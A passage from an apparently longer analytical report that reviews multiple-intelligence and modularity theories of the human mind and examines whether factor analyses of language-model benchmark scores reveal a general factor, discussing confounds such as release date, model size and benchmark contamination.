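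Davis and colleagues acknowledge that these results count against strong versions of the theory, but suggest that standard psychometric tests may be responsible. They prefer Project Spectrum, an assessment in which young children work with materials in a classroom. In one study of first-grade pupils at risk of failing, 13 of 15 had an identifiable strength in an area such as movement, music or social understanding. This may well be useful to a teacher, but it is weak evidence for independence, because most children are better at some things than others even if g is important. Gardner also can't dismiss standard tests entirely, because support from them is one of his own criteria for an intelligence.

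In a 2006 review, the psychologist Lynn Waterhouse made the broader criticism that the theory lacked empirical support, and argued that teachers should not build on it. Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, reply that the theory is a synthesis of hundreds of empirical studies. They compare it to evolution and plate tectonics, which became more credible as evidence accumulated rather than through a single experiment. They also claim only that the intelligences are "relatively independent", and say correlations between them might reflect how they interact.

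This reply makes the theory difficult to refute, because it can accommodate both high and low correlations. Davis and colleagues do propose one test, predicting that abilities within an intelligence, such as rhythm and melody, will correlate more strongly with each other than with abilities in other intelligences. But CHC theory makes the same prediction about its broad abilities, so passing the test would not be evidence against g. Gardner now emphasises that everybody has all the intelligences and that no two people have exactly the same profile. Both claims could be true even if g accounts for half of the differences between people.

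### Sternberg's three abilities

Sternberg (2005), in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, within one's own society and culture. He thinks people do this through a combination of three abilities:

- **Analytical intelligence** applies to fairly familiar, abstract problems, such as completing a series of numbers.
- **Creative intelligence** applies to relatively novel problems.
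- **Practical intelligence** applies to everyday life, where people adapt to their surroundings, change them or find new ones.

Unlike Gardner, Sternberg doesn't think each ability has its own mental processes. He thinks all three use the same ones, such as defining a problem, choosing a strategy and working out which information is relevant. He distinguishes the abilities by the kind of task they are applied to, and argues that different people do well on different kinds.

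One of his creative tests uses invented concepts such as "grue", which describes objects that are green until the year 2000 and blue afterwards. People have to predict an object's future colour from incomplete information. Other tests ask for cartoon captions or short stories, which trained judges rate. The practical tests mostly measure *tacit knowledge*, meaning what people need to know to work effectively but are not explicitly taught. In one problem, salespeople rate ways of selling a cheap, overstocked photocopier.

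The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test covers analytical, creative and practical abilities. It tests each with one essay and three multiple-choice tests, which use words, numbers and figures. Sternberg and his colleagues gave it to 326 high school students and found a separate factor for each ability, with no correlation between the factors.

The format of the tests could explain much of this apparently strong evidence for independence. Sternberg himself attributes the lack of correlation to the essays. Multiple-choice tests correlated well with one another and much less with essays. The analytical factor depended most on multiple-choice questions, while the creative and practical factors depended most on their essays. The students also seem to be the same 326 whom Sternberg describes later in the article as gifted "by any standard whatsoever". If schools pick some students for one talent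 and others for another, students weaker in one will tend to be stronger in the other, which lowers the correlations.

A larger study used only the multiple-choice questions, with 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain. A model with a single general factor fitted relatively poorly, and the best of the five models had three factors that were allowed to correlate. This supports distinguishing the three abilities, but it doesn't rule out a general factor above them, because such a factor would fit three positive correlations almost automatically, as with the three tests in the first section.

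### Is practical intelligence separate from g?

Sternberg's best evidence comes from tests of tacit knowledge. Scores on a test for academics correlated at about 0.5 with scores on a test for managers, but scores on such tests did not correlate with scores on conventional intelligence tests. He concludes that practical ability may have a general factor of its own, and that neither this factor nor g is truly general. He reports that tacit knowledge tests predict job performance at least as well as conventional intelligence tests. In research on military leadership with 562 participants, tacit knowledge predicted ratings of effectiveness, but a conventional intelligence test did not significantly predict them.

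Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, argued that the case for practical intelligence made by Sternberg and seven co-authors in a 2000 book "collapses" under scrutiny. According to her, they ignored considerable evidence against their theory and reported results selectively. Their claim to have found a second general ability relied on a small number of mostly poorly documented studies in five occupations, which she thought could not displace g whatever their results. Sternberg replied in the same journal with *Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence*, and in 2005 he still defended both the independence and the predictive value of practical intelligence.

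Gottfredson's objection weakens the claim that there are independent intelligences more than the claim that intelligence tests omit some abilities. An unreliable test will not correlate with anything, so it is easy to get a correlation near zero by accident. In one of Sternberg's studies of social intelligence, 40 people judged from photographs whether a couple was real and which of two people was the other's supervisor. The two tasks did not correlate with intelligence tests or with each other. Sternberg took this as a sign that the skills are very specific, but a study of 40 people would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. Managers are also a selected group who probably vary less in g than the general public, which reduces any correlation between their g and their tacit knowledge.

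Studies that predict performance give better evidence that conventional tests leave something out. In a study of managers, tacit knowledge improved the prediction of performance in a simulation even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and other measures. Sternberg's Rainbow Project tested 1,015 students at 15 institutions, and its creative and practical tests improved on the SAT, the American college admissions test, in predicting first-year grades. Both results could hold even if practical intelligence were not independent of g. Sternberg and his collaborators don't want to discard conventional tests. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko and colleagues accept that these tests predict performance in many situations and say they would not want to replace them with tests of practical intelligence.

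A study in Kenya illustrates the difference between the two claims. Sternberg's team tested 85 village children on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the children used about once a week on themselves or others. This knowledge did not correlate with scores on a reasoning test, and it correlated negatively with vocabulary. The researchers proposed that some families prepare their children for village life and others for school, so children who learn more of one kind learn less of the other. A conventional test would have missed something these children needed to know, but the negative correlation may only reflect how the children spent their time.

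### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is a clearer example of an ability that conventional tests omit but that is not independent of g. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) combined 15 measures of five established abilities, such as fluid intelligence and visual processing, with six measures of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. They compared models with a single factor, several correlated factors, a hierarchy and a bifactor structure. They concluded that emotional intelligence belongs with the other broad abilities in the second layer of CHC theory, below g.

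Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion using different measures and data from 830 people. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one test, though the ability's boundaries are still unclear. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence*, a study of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, found that skills in regulating one's own emotions were distinct from the others. This loosely fits Gardner's distinction between understanding oneself and understanding other people.

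### What a benchmark can take from the plural theories

A theory of multiple intelligences can justify a longer list of domains even if those intelligences are not independent. A psychologist testing people might save time by dropping a domain that correlates strongly with g, but a machine that is excellent at mathematics might still be poor at classifying plants or noticing that somebody is upset. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner when they question whether general intelligence is a real phenomenon. Visser's results weaken the support they draw from Gardner, but not their separate point that IQ scores may not correlate with other abilities in machines as they do in humans.

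Emotional ability has the best claim to be on the list because it forms a recognisable group of skills in several datasets. Practical ability also belongs there, even if Gottfredson is right about g, because a list that left out most of what people do at work wouldn't seem to cover "virtually all domains". Whether music and movement belong depends on what counts as cognitive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that even grasping an object with five fingers requires intelligence. If they are right, a system that can't control a body has a gap in its cognitive profile.

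Gardner's theory also suggests a different way of dividing the list. CHC theory includes broad abilities such as memory and processing speed, which apply to many kinds of content, while Gardner divides by content and expects each kind to have its own memory. A benchmark could do both by testing memory for words, melodies and faces separately, but the list could then grow indefinitely. The psychologist J. P. Guilford combined four kinds of content, five operations and six kinds of product to get 120 abilities, and later raised the total to 150. Gardner stopped at eight partly for the sake of teachers, but an automated benchmark can handle many more.

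The tests would need more work than the list. Gardner wants each intelligence tested with several tasks in a natural setting, because a written exam on social situations may mainly measure language. Scoring can also be a problem. When Elena Grigorenko and Sternberg tested practical intelligence in Russia, some questions had no agreed right answer, such as how to protect the value of one's savings, so they counted the most popular answer as correct. A machine that gave better advice than most people would lose marks under this scoring.

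## Is the mind built from modules?

Gardner expected each intelligence to have its own representation in the brain. Test scores alone can't show whether this is true. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly debated it as a question about modules, which are specialised mental mechanisms that work largely independently of each other. They mainly disagree about whether only perception and language depend on modules, or whether reasoning and planning do too.

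### Fodor's nine marks

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor began the modern debate with his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use that database and whatever is currently reaching the senses, but not the rest of what the person knows. He calls this restriction *information encapsulation*.

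In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length have arrowheads that point inwards on one and outwards on the other. The lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, so this knowledge doesn't seem to reach the visual system. Fodor compares this to blinking when a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye. He thought that perception involves inference, like thinking, but is unaffected by most of our beliefs and wishes, like a reflex. This helps an animal survive, because its hopes don't determine what it sees.

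Encapsulation is the most important of Fodor's nine marks of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the other eight roughly as follows:

- domain specificity: it handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or colours
- mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to, so English speakers can't hear English as mere noise
- speed: it takes half a second or less
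- shallow outputs: it produces simple classifications, such as "dog", but not theoretical ones, such as "proton"
- limited central access: the person is aware of the result but not of the steps that led to it
- fixed neural architecture: it has its own brain circuitry
- characteristic breakdown: damage can disable it and spare other abilities, as when people lose the ability to recognise faces
- characteristic development: it matures on a schedule, as when children say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24

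A system doesn't need all nine marks to count as a module, but it should have most of them to an appreciable degree.

Some experiments suggest that even perception is not fully encapsulated. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, so hearing affects what they see. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence is about an axle and "peel" if it is about an orange. Other apparent effects on perception may instead be effects on judgement. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who had thrown a light one did, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters told them to report only how far away it looked. Perception is therefore probably not fully encapsulated, but illusions show that much of what we know has no effect on it.

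### Why Fodor excluded reasoning

Fodor thought that only part of the mind consists of modules. He argued that when people decide what to believe, anything they know could turn out to be relevant. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy", he wrote, if we could only find the connection. We also judge a new idea partly by how well it fits with everything else we believe. A system limited to its own database could do neither, so the system that forms our beliefs can't be encapsulated.

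This made Fodor pessimistic about psychology. Scientists can study a module in isolation because the rest of the mind has little effect on how it works. He thought a process with access to everything was much harder to study, and proposed a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. If he is right, there are no modules for science, strategy or planning, which are among the abilities that matter most to a definition of superintelligence.

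### Massive modularity

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, disagreed. So did Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, who argued that modules also handle reasoning and decision making, a view called massive modularity. In *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange* (1992) and related work, Cosmides and Tooby start from the recurring problems our ancestors faced, such as finding food and choosing mates. If a specialised mechanism solves each problem faster and more reliably than a general one, natural selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms. *Reason and less* describes the result as a mind with thousands of them.

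The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well as specialised mechanisms, much as one cook can make bread and curry by following two recipes. People may therefore have inherited or learned a great deal of specialised knowledge without having a specialised mechanism to use it.

Carruthers also argues that a mind that consulted everything it knew before each decision would never finish, so each of its systems must be unable to reach some of that information. But a system can have access to everything without consulting all of it, just as someone can find a recipe in a library with open shelves without reading every book.

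Part of the dispute is about the word "module". Carruthers drops most of the features Fodor associated with modules, including speed and shallow outputs. His modules can use some information from elsewhere in the mind, though not all of it, and they can share parts. *Modularity in Cognition* goes further and argues that critics have missed the main idea, that mechanisms specialise in particular functions. On these looser definitions, reasoning could be modular, as Carruthers claims, even if Fodor is right that it is not encapsulated. The looser claim is easier to defend, but we can infer less from it about whether one ability can change without affecting the others.

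In 2000 Fodor replied with what he called the *input problem*. If each reasoning module deals with only one kind of problem, some mechanism has to send each problem to the right module. To send a broken promise to a module for social exchange, for example, the mechanism must first recognise it as a case of social exchange. Because it has to examine problems of every kind, it can't be a specialised module itself.

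The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered by comparing modules to enzymes, which float among many molecules and bind only to those that fit. Perceptual systems could put their results in a shared workspace, where each module would pick up whatever matched its template. This removes the need for a central dispatcher, so the input problem does not refute massive modularity. However, the templates must then recognize relevant inputs that may look nothing alike, such as a handshake and an invoice that are both part of an exchange.

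### The Wason selection task

The best-known evidence for massive modularity comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Behind each letter is a number, and behind each number is a letter. The rule is that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got this right. The most common answer, from 46% of them, was A and 4.

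Now suppose the cards describe four people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The two puzzles seem to have the same logical form, but *Reason and less* reports that this kind of change raises the success rate from about 6% to about 80%.

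Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained the difference by proposing that natural selection gave people special procedures for reasoning about exchanges. Cooperation for mutual benefit can evolve only if cooperators can detect cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. In this account, people look for cheaters in the bar puzzle but not in the puzzle with letters and numbers.

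A rival explanation is that people have to find out whether a rule is true in the first puzzle, while in the second they accept the rule and look for someone who is breaking it. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law but doesn't make it false. *A cheater-detection module?* notes that people generally solve the task when the rule is about what someone must do. They may be good at spotting violations of such rules, whether or not anybody has cheated.

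To test this, Cosmides and two co-authors varied the stories (*Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, 2010). They found that rules about what people must do did not, as a class, prompt a search for violations. People also did not look for violations of exchange rules when the violations were accidental or did not benefit the violator, or when the situation would have made cheating difficult. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation. *Reasoning about Social Exchange*, from Cosmides and Tooby's Center for Evolutionary Psychology, concludes that the whole body of results "rules out every alternative hypothesis we know of".

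That conclusion seems too strong. A sensible person without any special module would also think deliberate, profitable violations the ones worth checking. In *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, Sperber and Girotto argued that the hypothesis had not really been tested, because researchers had relied almost entirely on this one puzzle. Sperber made this criticism even though he himself defends massive modularity.

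Two further findings give reason to doubt that people have a separate mechanism for catching cheaters. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that the subject matter of a problem also affects how well AI systems reason, although they have no evolutionary history of exchanging favours. However, they learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the pattern from us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients who have trouble reasoning about social exchange tend to have other social difficulties too. The experiments show that content makes a large difference to reasoning, but not that such a mechanism causes the difference.

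### What two patients can show

Brain damage gives more direct evidence about mechanisms, but it is easy to misread. Suppose two tasks use the same mental resource. Repeating a phone number takes 30 units of it, and remembering a story until tomorrow takes 60. A patient left with 45 units after an injury can repeat the number but can't remember the story. The patient seems to have lost one ability and kept another, but the injury only reduced a resource that both tasks use.

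Damage to that resource could not produce the opposite pattern, because anyone with enough left for the story would also have enough for the number. Finding both kinds of patient, which psychologists call a *double dissociation*, therefore counts against the explanation that one task is just harder.

The classic example comes from two patients, H.M. and K.F. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could repeat a string of digits about as well as other people, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. K.F., whom Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described in 1970, could reliably repeat only one or two digits after a head injury, yet he performed normally on tests of long-term learning. Together, the two cases suggest that holding something in mind for a few seconds and storing it for years depend on at least partly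 different mechanisms.

The inference can go wrong in several ways. The name of a test may not describe the mechanism that has failed. K.F. did better with digits that he read than with digits that he heard, so he had not lost short-term memory in general. Chance can also produce opposite cases. Scores on two tests of the same ability never agree perfectly, so a researcher who examines enough patients will find some who do better on each. If journals publish only the most striking cases, these may look like a double dissociation.

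Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two modules. In a city with one road network, closing one bridge might cut off the airport but not the harbour, while closing another might do the reverse. The closures would show only that the routes to the two places differ somewhere, not that each place has its own network.

### A network for language

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reports a double dissociation between language and reasoning, based on many patients. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what somebody else believes. Other patients have trouble reasoning but seem to have full command of language.

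Brain scans of healthy people support this. Researchers locate each person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read made-up words. Then they check what those areas do during other tasks. The areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, but show little activity during arithmetic, logic puzzles, memory tasks and the reading of computer code. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, gave 52 people up to five of six different reading tasks, from pressing a button after each sentence to answering questions about its meaning. The comparison identified the same language areas each time.

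These results apply most clearly to adults, and language may matter more while the mind is developing. Deaf children who spend years with almost no access to language can still learn mathematics and reason through chains of cause and effect, but some aspects of their reasoning develop late. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that someone may yet find a kind of thinking that engages the language areas.

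### A network for hard tasks

Other parts of the brain seem to be general. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls one set of areas, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, the *multiple-demand network* because it becomes more active during many different kinds of difficult task. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped it in 449 people using three comparisons:

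- matching each picture to the one shown two steps earlier, compared with watching for a single target
- hard comparisons of shapes and textures, compared with easy ones
- arithmetic, compared with listening to stories

They divided the surface of each half of the brain into 180 areas and found a core of 10 that responded strongly to all three comparisons. Another 17 formed a weaker outer group. Individual areas responded slightly more to some tasks than others, but they worked together on all of them. Which sense a task uses seems to matter little. In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, making a visual task harder and making an auditory task harder had almost identical effects across the brain.

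Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues therefore studied 80 people with brain damage. They estimated how far each patient's scores on reasoning puzzles had fallen and how much of the damage lay in the multiple-demand and language networks. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had larger losses (a correlation of −0.30), but damage to the language network made no clear difference (0.04).

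The pattern reversed for verbal fluency, where patients had a minute to list words beginning with a given letter. After the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, damage to the language network correlated with lower scores (−0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand network had no significant correlation with scores (0.17). A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variance, so patients with similar damage could have very different losses. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia.

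The location of the general network is less certain. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* tested 227 patients on a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices and found impaired reasoning only in those with frontal damage, especially on the right. If the parietal areas were equally important, damage there should have lowered scores too.

The two networks fit Fodor's account fairly well, since one specialises in language and the other works on almost anything difficult. But Fodor expected general thinking to be spread diffusely across the brain, and the multiple-demand network has recognisable parts. Fedorenko and colleagues also describe a third network that responds when people think about other people's minds, but not to language or to other demanding tasks, which gives some support for specialisation in higher thought. None of these findings shows that a network is encapsulated,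 because a scan shows where activity occurs, not what information is available there.

### Do psychological categories match brain systems?

Researchers have often linked a brain area to one task and later found it active in others. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, seems to take part in recognising actions. The psychologist Russell Poldrack has warned against inferring a particular mental process from activity in an area.

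Suppose a brain area is active in 80% of tasks that involve faces and 40% of tasks that don't, and that 20 out of 100 tasks involve faces. The area will be active in 16 of those 20 tasks and in 32 of the other 80. If we know only that the area was active, the chance that the task involved faces is just 16 in 48, or one in three.

Some of this apparent sharing may come from averaging over people whose brains differ slightly. *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual* located areas separately in each participant. One area became more active as the memory load increased, whether people were remembering letters, faces, scenes or words. Activity in a nearby language area hardly changed. Averaging over many people could blur two such areas into one that seems to do both jobs.

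Better maps won't help if the psychological category itself is wrong. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), with Poldrack as last author, tested whether self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for longer-term goals, is a valid category. They gave 522 people 37 tasks, such as stopping a movement on a signal, and 22 surveys about traits such as impulsivity. If tasks and surveys both measure self-regulation, scores on one should help to predict scores on the other, but they barely did.

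The surveys also predicted outcomes such as drinking, smoking, mental health and income better than the tasks did. On average, the surveys accounted for about 10% of the variance in these outcomes and the tasks for about 1%. Single task scores were often unreliable, but the tasks still predicted little when the researchers combined the scores into factors that were stable when people repeated the tests.

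The surveys may still have measured self-regulation poorly. The outcomes were also self-reported, and people who drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive because they drink. The participants were online workers, who may not represent the full range of human self-control. Still, Eisenberg and colleagues have a good case that "self-regulation" covers several different things. A benchmark that reported a machine's score on a stop-signal task as its "self-control" would be misleading, because the task doesn't measure self-control in general even in people.

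### Why modules are compatible with g

People who are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others, a pattern called the positive manifold. In 2011 the psychologists Cristina Rabaglia, Gary Marcus and Sean Lane argued that this pattern counts against massive modularity, because it is hard to explain if separate modules handle different kinds of reasoning.

One possible answer is that modules share parts. A car's headlights and wipers can fail separately, but a weak battery affects both. The multiple-demand network could be one such shared part, as process overlap theory would suggest. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports brain scans of 60 young adults during 12 sections of an intelligence test. Brain activity in a pair of sections overlapped by 0.8 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

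A large g is no evidence against modules, because completely separate modules could also produce one. Suppose the mind had ten such modules, and influences that act on all of them, such as genes and childhood nutrition, accounted for half of the variance in each. Any two modules would then correlate 0.5, and the first principal component would capture (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the total variance, which is within the usual range for human test batteries. Yet an injury could destroy one module and leave the other nine untouched.

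### Why a map of modules is not a list of domains

A complete map of the mind's modules would help a tester decide which abilities to measure separately. For example, some patients speak fluently but reason badly, so a test of language can't replace a test of reasoning.

A map of the mind's modules would be a poor list of domains. Fodor's modules include systems for perceiving colour, recognising voices and working out the grammar of a sentence, which are much narrower than the domains in any definition of superintelligence. His account also has no modules for reasoning, so a list based on it would omit scientific research. Massive modularity adds modules for reasoning, but they evolved to solve our ancestors' problems, such as finding mates and catching cheaters, so none is specific to writing software. When people read computer code, they rely on the multiple-demand network, which they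 also use for arithmetic and puzzles, but a tester would still want to measure each of these skills separately.

Most useful work also combines several mechanisms. A doctor making a diagnosis has to look at a scan, listen to the patient, remember similar cases and decide which details matter. Good scores on each part don't guarantee a good diagnosis. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) notes that complex, lifelike tasks can reveal problems that standard laboratory tests miss. In earlier studies, loss of fluid intelligence predicted how badly patients did on several standard tests of executive function, but not on a more lifelike task. A benchmark should therefore include some whole tasks, even if we already know which mechanisms people use for them.

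## Do the abilities of AI systems divide along the same lines?

People who score well in one domain tend to score well in others, and test scores also group into broad abilities such as memory and reasoning. Neither pattern has to hold for machines, which are built differently and learn differently. Researchers have looked for both patterns in language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and are the basis of most current AI systems.

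### Models as test-takers

A factor analysis of people starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. To study AI systems, researchers replace the people with models and the tests with benchmarks. They calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across the models, then look for factors in the usual way.

The cognitive scientist Ryan Burnell and three colleagues, including Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, made the first attempt to answer this question in 2023. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes their analysis of 29 models released between mid-2021 and early 2023. The team found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the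 factors were not independent. The three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, as the team expected with so few models.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They tried to sort the benchmarks into categories from CHC theory, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but could not get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with one general factor and one narrower factor did fit. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and the narrower one combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

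This was a general factor much like the one in people, but without the broad abilities that people have below it. The benchmarks may be part of the reason, because nobody designed them to separate those abilities. A mathematical word problem, for example, requires reading, knowledge and reasoning at once.

### One large factor in newer models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions. Only one factor was larger than chance would produce, based on a comparison with random data of the same size, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.77 on this factor.

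In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called WILD, in which 65 models from 26 organisations answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

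They also tested how useful these factors are for prediction. Given a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, their method could predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. This would be impossible if the tasks had little in common. But the smaller factors mattered too. With 128 questions, a version of the method with three abilities made better predictions on every task than a version with one. The extra abilities helped a lot with the model that was hardest to predict, which its developers had specialised in mathematics.

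The first component usually explains only 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, so machine abilities may look more unified than human abilities. However, a collection of AI models is very different from a sample of people.

### Why unrelated skills can correlate

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything. This alone can produce a general factor, as in this invented example:

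| Model | Year | Translation | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 2023 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 2025 | 60 | 60 |
| F | 2025 | 60 | 80 |
| G | 2025 | 80 | 60 |
| H | 2025 | 80 | 80 |

Within each year, translation and chess scores are unrelated. Of the two 2023 models that score 20 in translation, one scores 20 in chess and the other scores 40, and the same is true of the two that score 40 in translation. Yet across all eight models, translation and chess have a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component captures 90% of the variance. If five skills followed this pattern, the first component would still capture 84%.

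We can remove the effect of time by subtracting each year's average, which is 30 in 2023 and 70 in 2025. Every score is then 10 points above or below its year's average, and the correlation is zero.

Krakauer made a similar correction to real scores from 19 models on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Progress over time therefore makes the general factor look larger than it is, but doesn't seem to account for all of it.

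The correlations also depend on which systems we include. If we add a chess program to the table, with a score of 0 in translation and 100 in chess, the correlation drops from 0.8 to about 0.16. The real studies used language models, most of them built for general use. They show that abilities correlate in such systems, but not that they must correlate in every machine.

### Model size, shared data and leaked questions

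Model size is another possible source of the general factor. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger models usually do better on most tasks. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Kearns examined this in 4,395 models, using 19 tasks that ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. This is not comparable with the 75% above, which is a share of the total variance. Model size predicted about 47% of the variation in that factor.

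Kearns then tried a model in which size influences abilities, and abilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve that starts near the level of guessing and flattens out near 100%. This time the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concluded that the single dominant factor had been a proxy for size.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped curve without including size, and the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change in the factors seems to come from the curve rather than from accounting for size. Because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, a general factor may still exist one level up, as it did with Thurstone's primary abilities. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the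 positive manifold but leaves a good deal unexplained.

The models are also related to each other. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of models on the leaderboard Kearns used are adaptations of a small number of base models. The sample therefore contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Even models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Better text could improve a model's performance in law, history and programming at once, even if the model handles each in a different way.

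A further problem is *contamination*, in which a model's training data contains questions from a benchmark, so the model can memorise the answers. If questions from several benchmarks leak into the same training data, scores on all of them rise together. If only one benchmark leaks, its correlations with the others may fall instead. Companies may also not release a model that is good at programming but bad at everything else, so the data would lack the kind of model that lowers the correlations.

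Time, size and training data help explain why some models are better than others, much as schooling helps explain differences between people. It is still reasonable to use one benchmark to predict another among similar models, but these factors make it risky to infer that the models have a single general mechanism, or that a system built differently would show the same pattern.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

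Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He grouped models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance. Among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 began to appear, it explained 64%.

The last period contained only four models, which is far too few. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on the same benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen by chance even more often.

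A more reliable comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of two periods. The first component's share fell from 92% in the period up to March 2024 to 77% in April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to companies specialising their models in different ways. Reasoning models can't be the main explanation, because the fall came before most of them were released.

The general factor may have weakened, but these data don't establish it, because the correlations could have fallen for other reasons. The first period was about twice as long as the second, so general progress had more time to inflate the correlations. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and as models get closer to full marks, the differences between them shrink and correlations tend to weaken. When Krakauer combined the models from all periods on the four benchmarks, the first component still explained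 more than 90% of the variance.

### Do the smaller factors match human abilities?

After removing the first component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, while school arithmetic grouped with writing short programs. Because the two mathematics benchmarks fell into different groups, the division looks more like one between hard and easy tasks than one between subjects.

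Krakauer also found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a trade-off between abilities. But the method produces negative correlations almost automatically. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so after it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. Five scores that add up to zero and have equal variance would have an average correlation of −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities.

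The three main factors in Kearns's final analysis also partly reflect how difficult the tasks are. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, and improves in fairly small models. The second covers sarcasm and judgements about causes, and improves in larger ones. The third covers tasks with many steps, such as keeping track of objects as people swap them, and is mostly present in the largest models.

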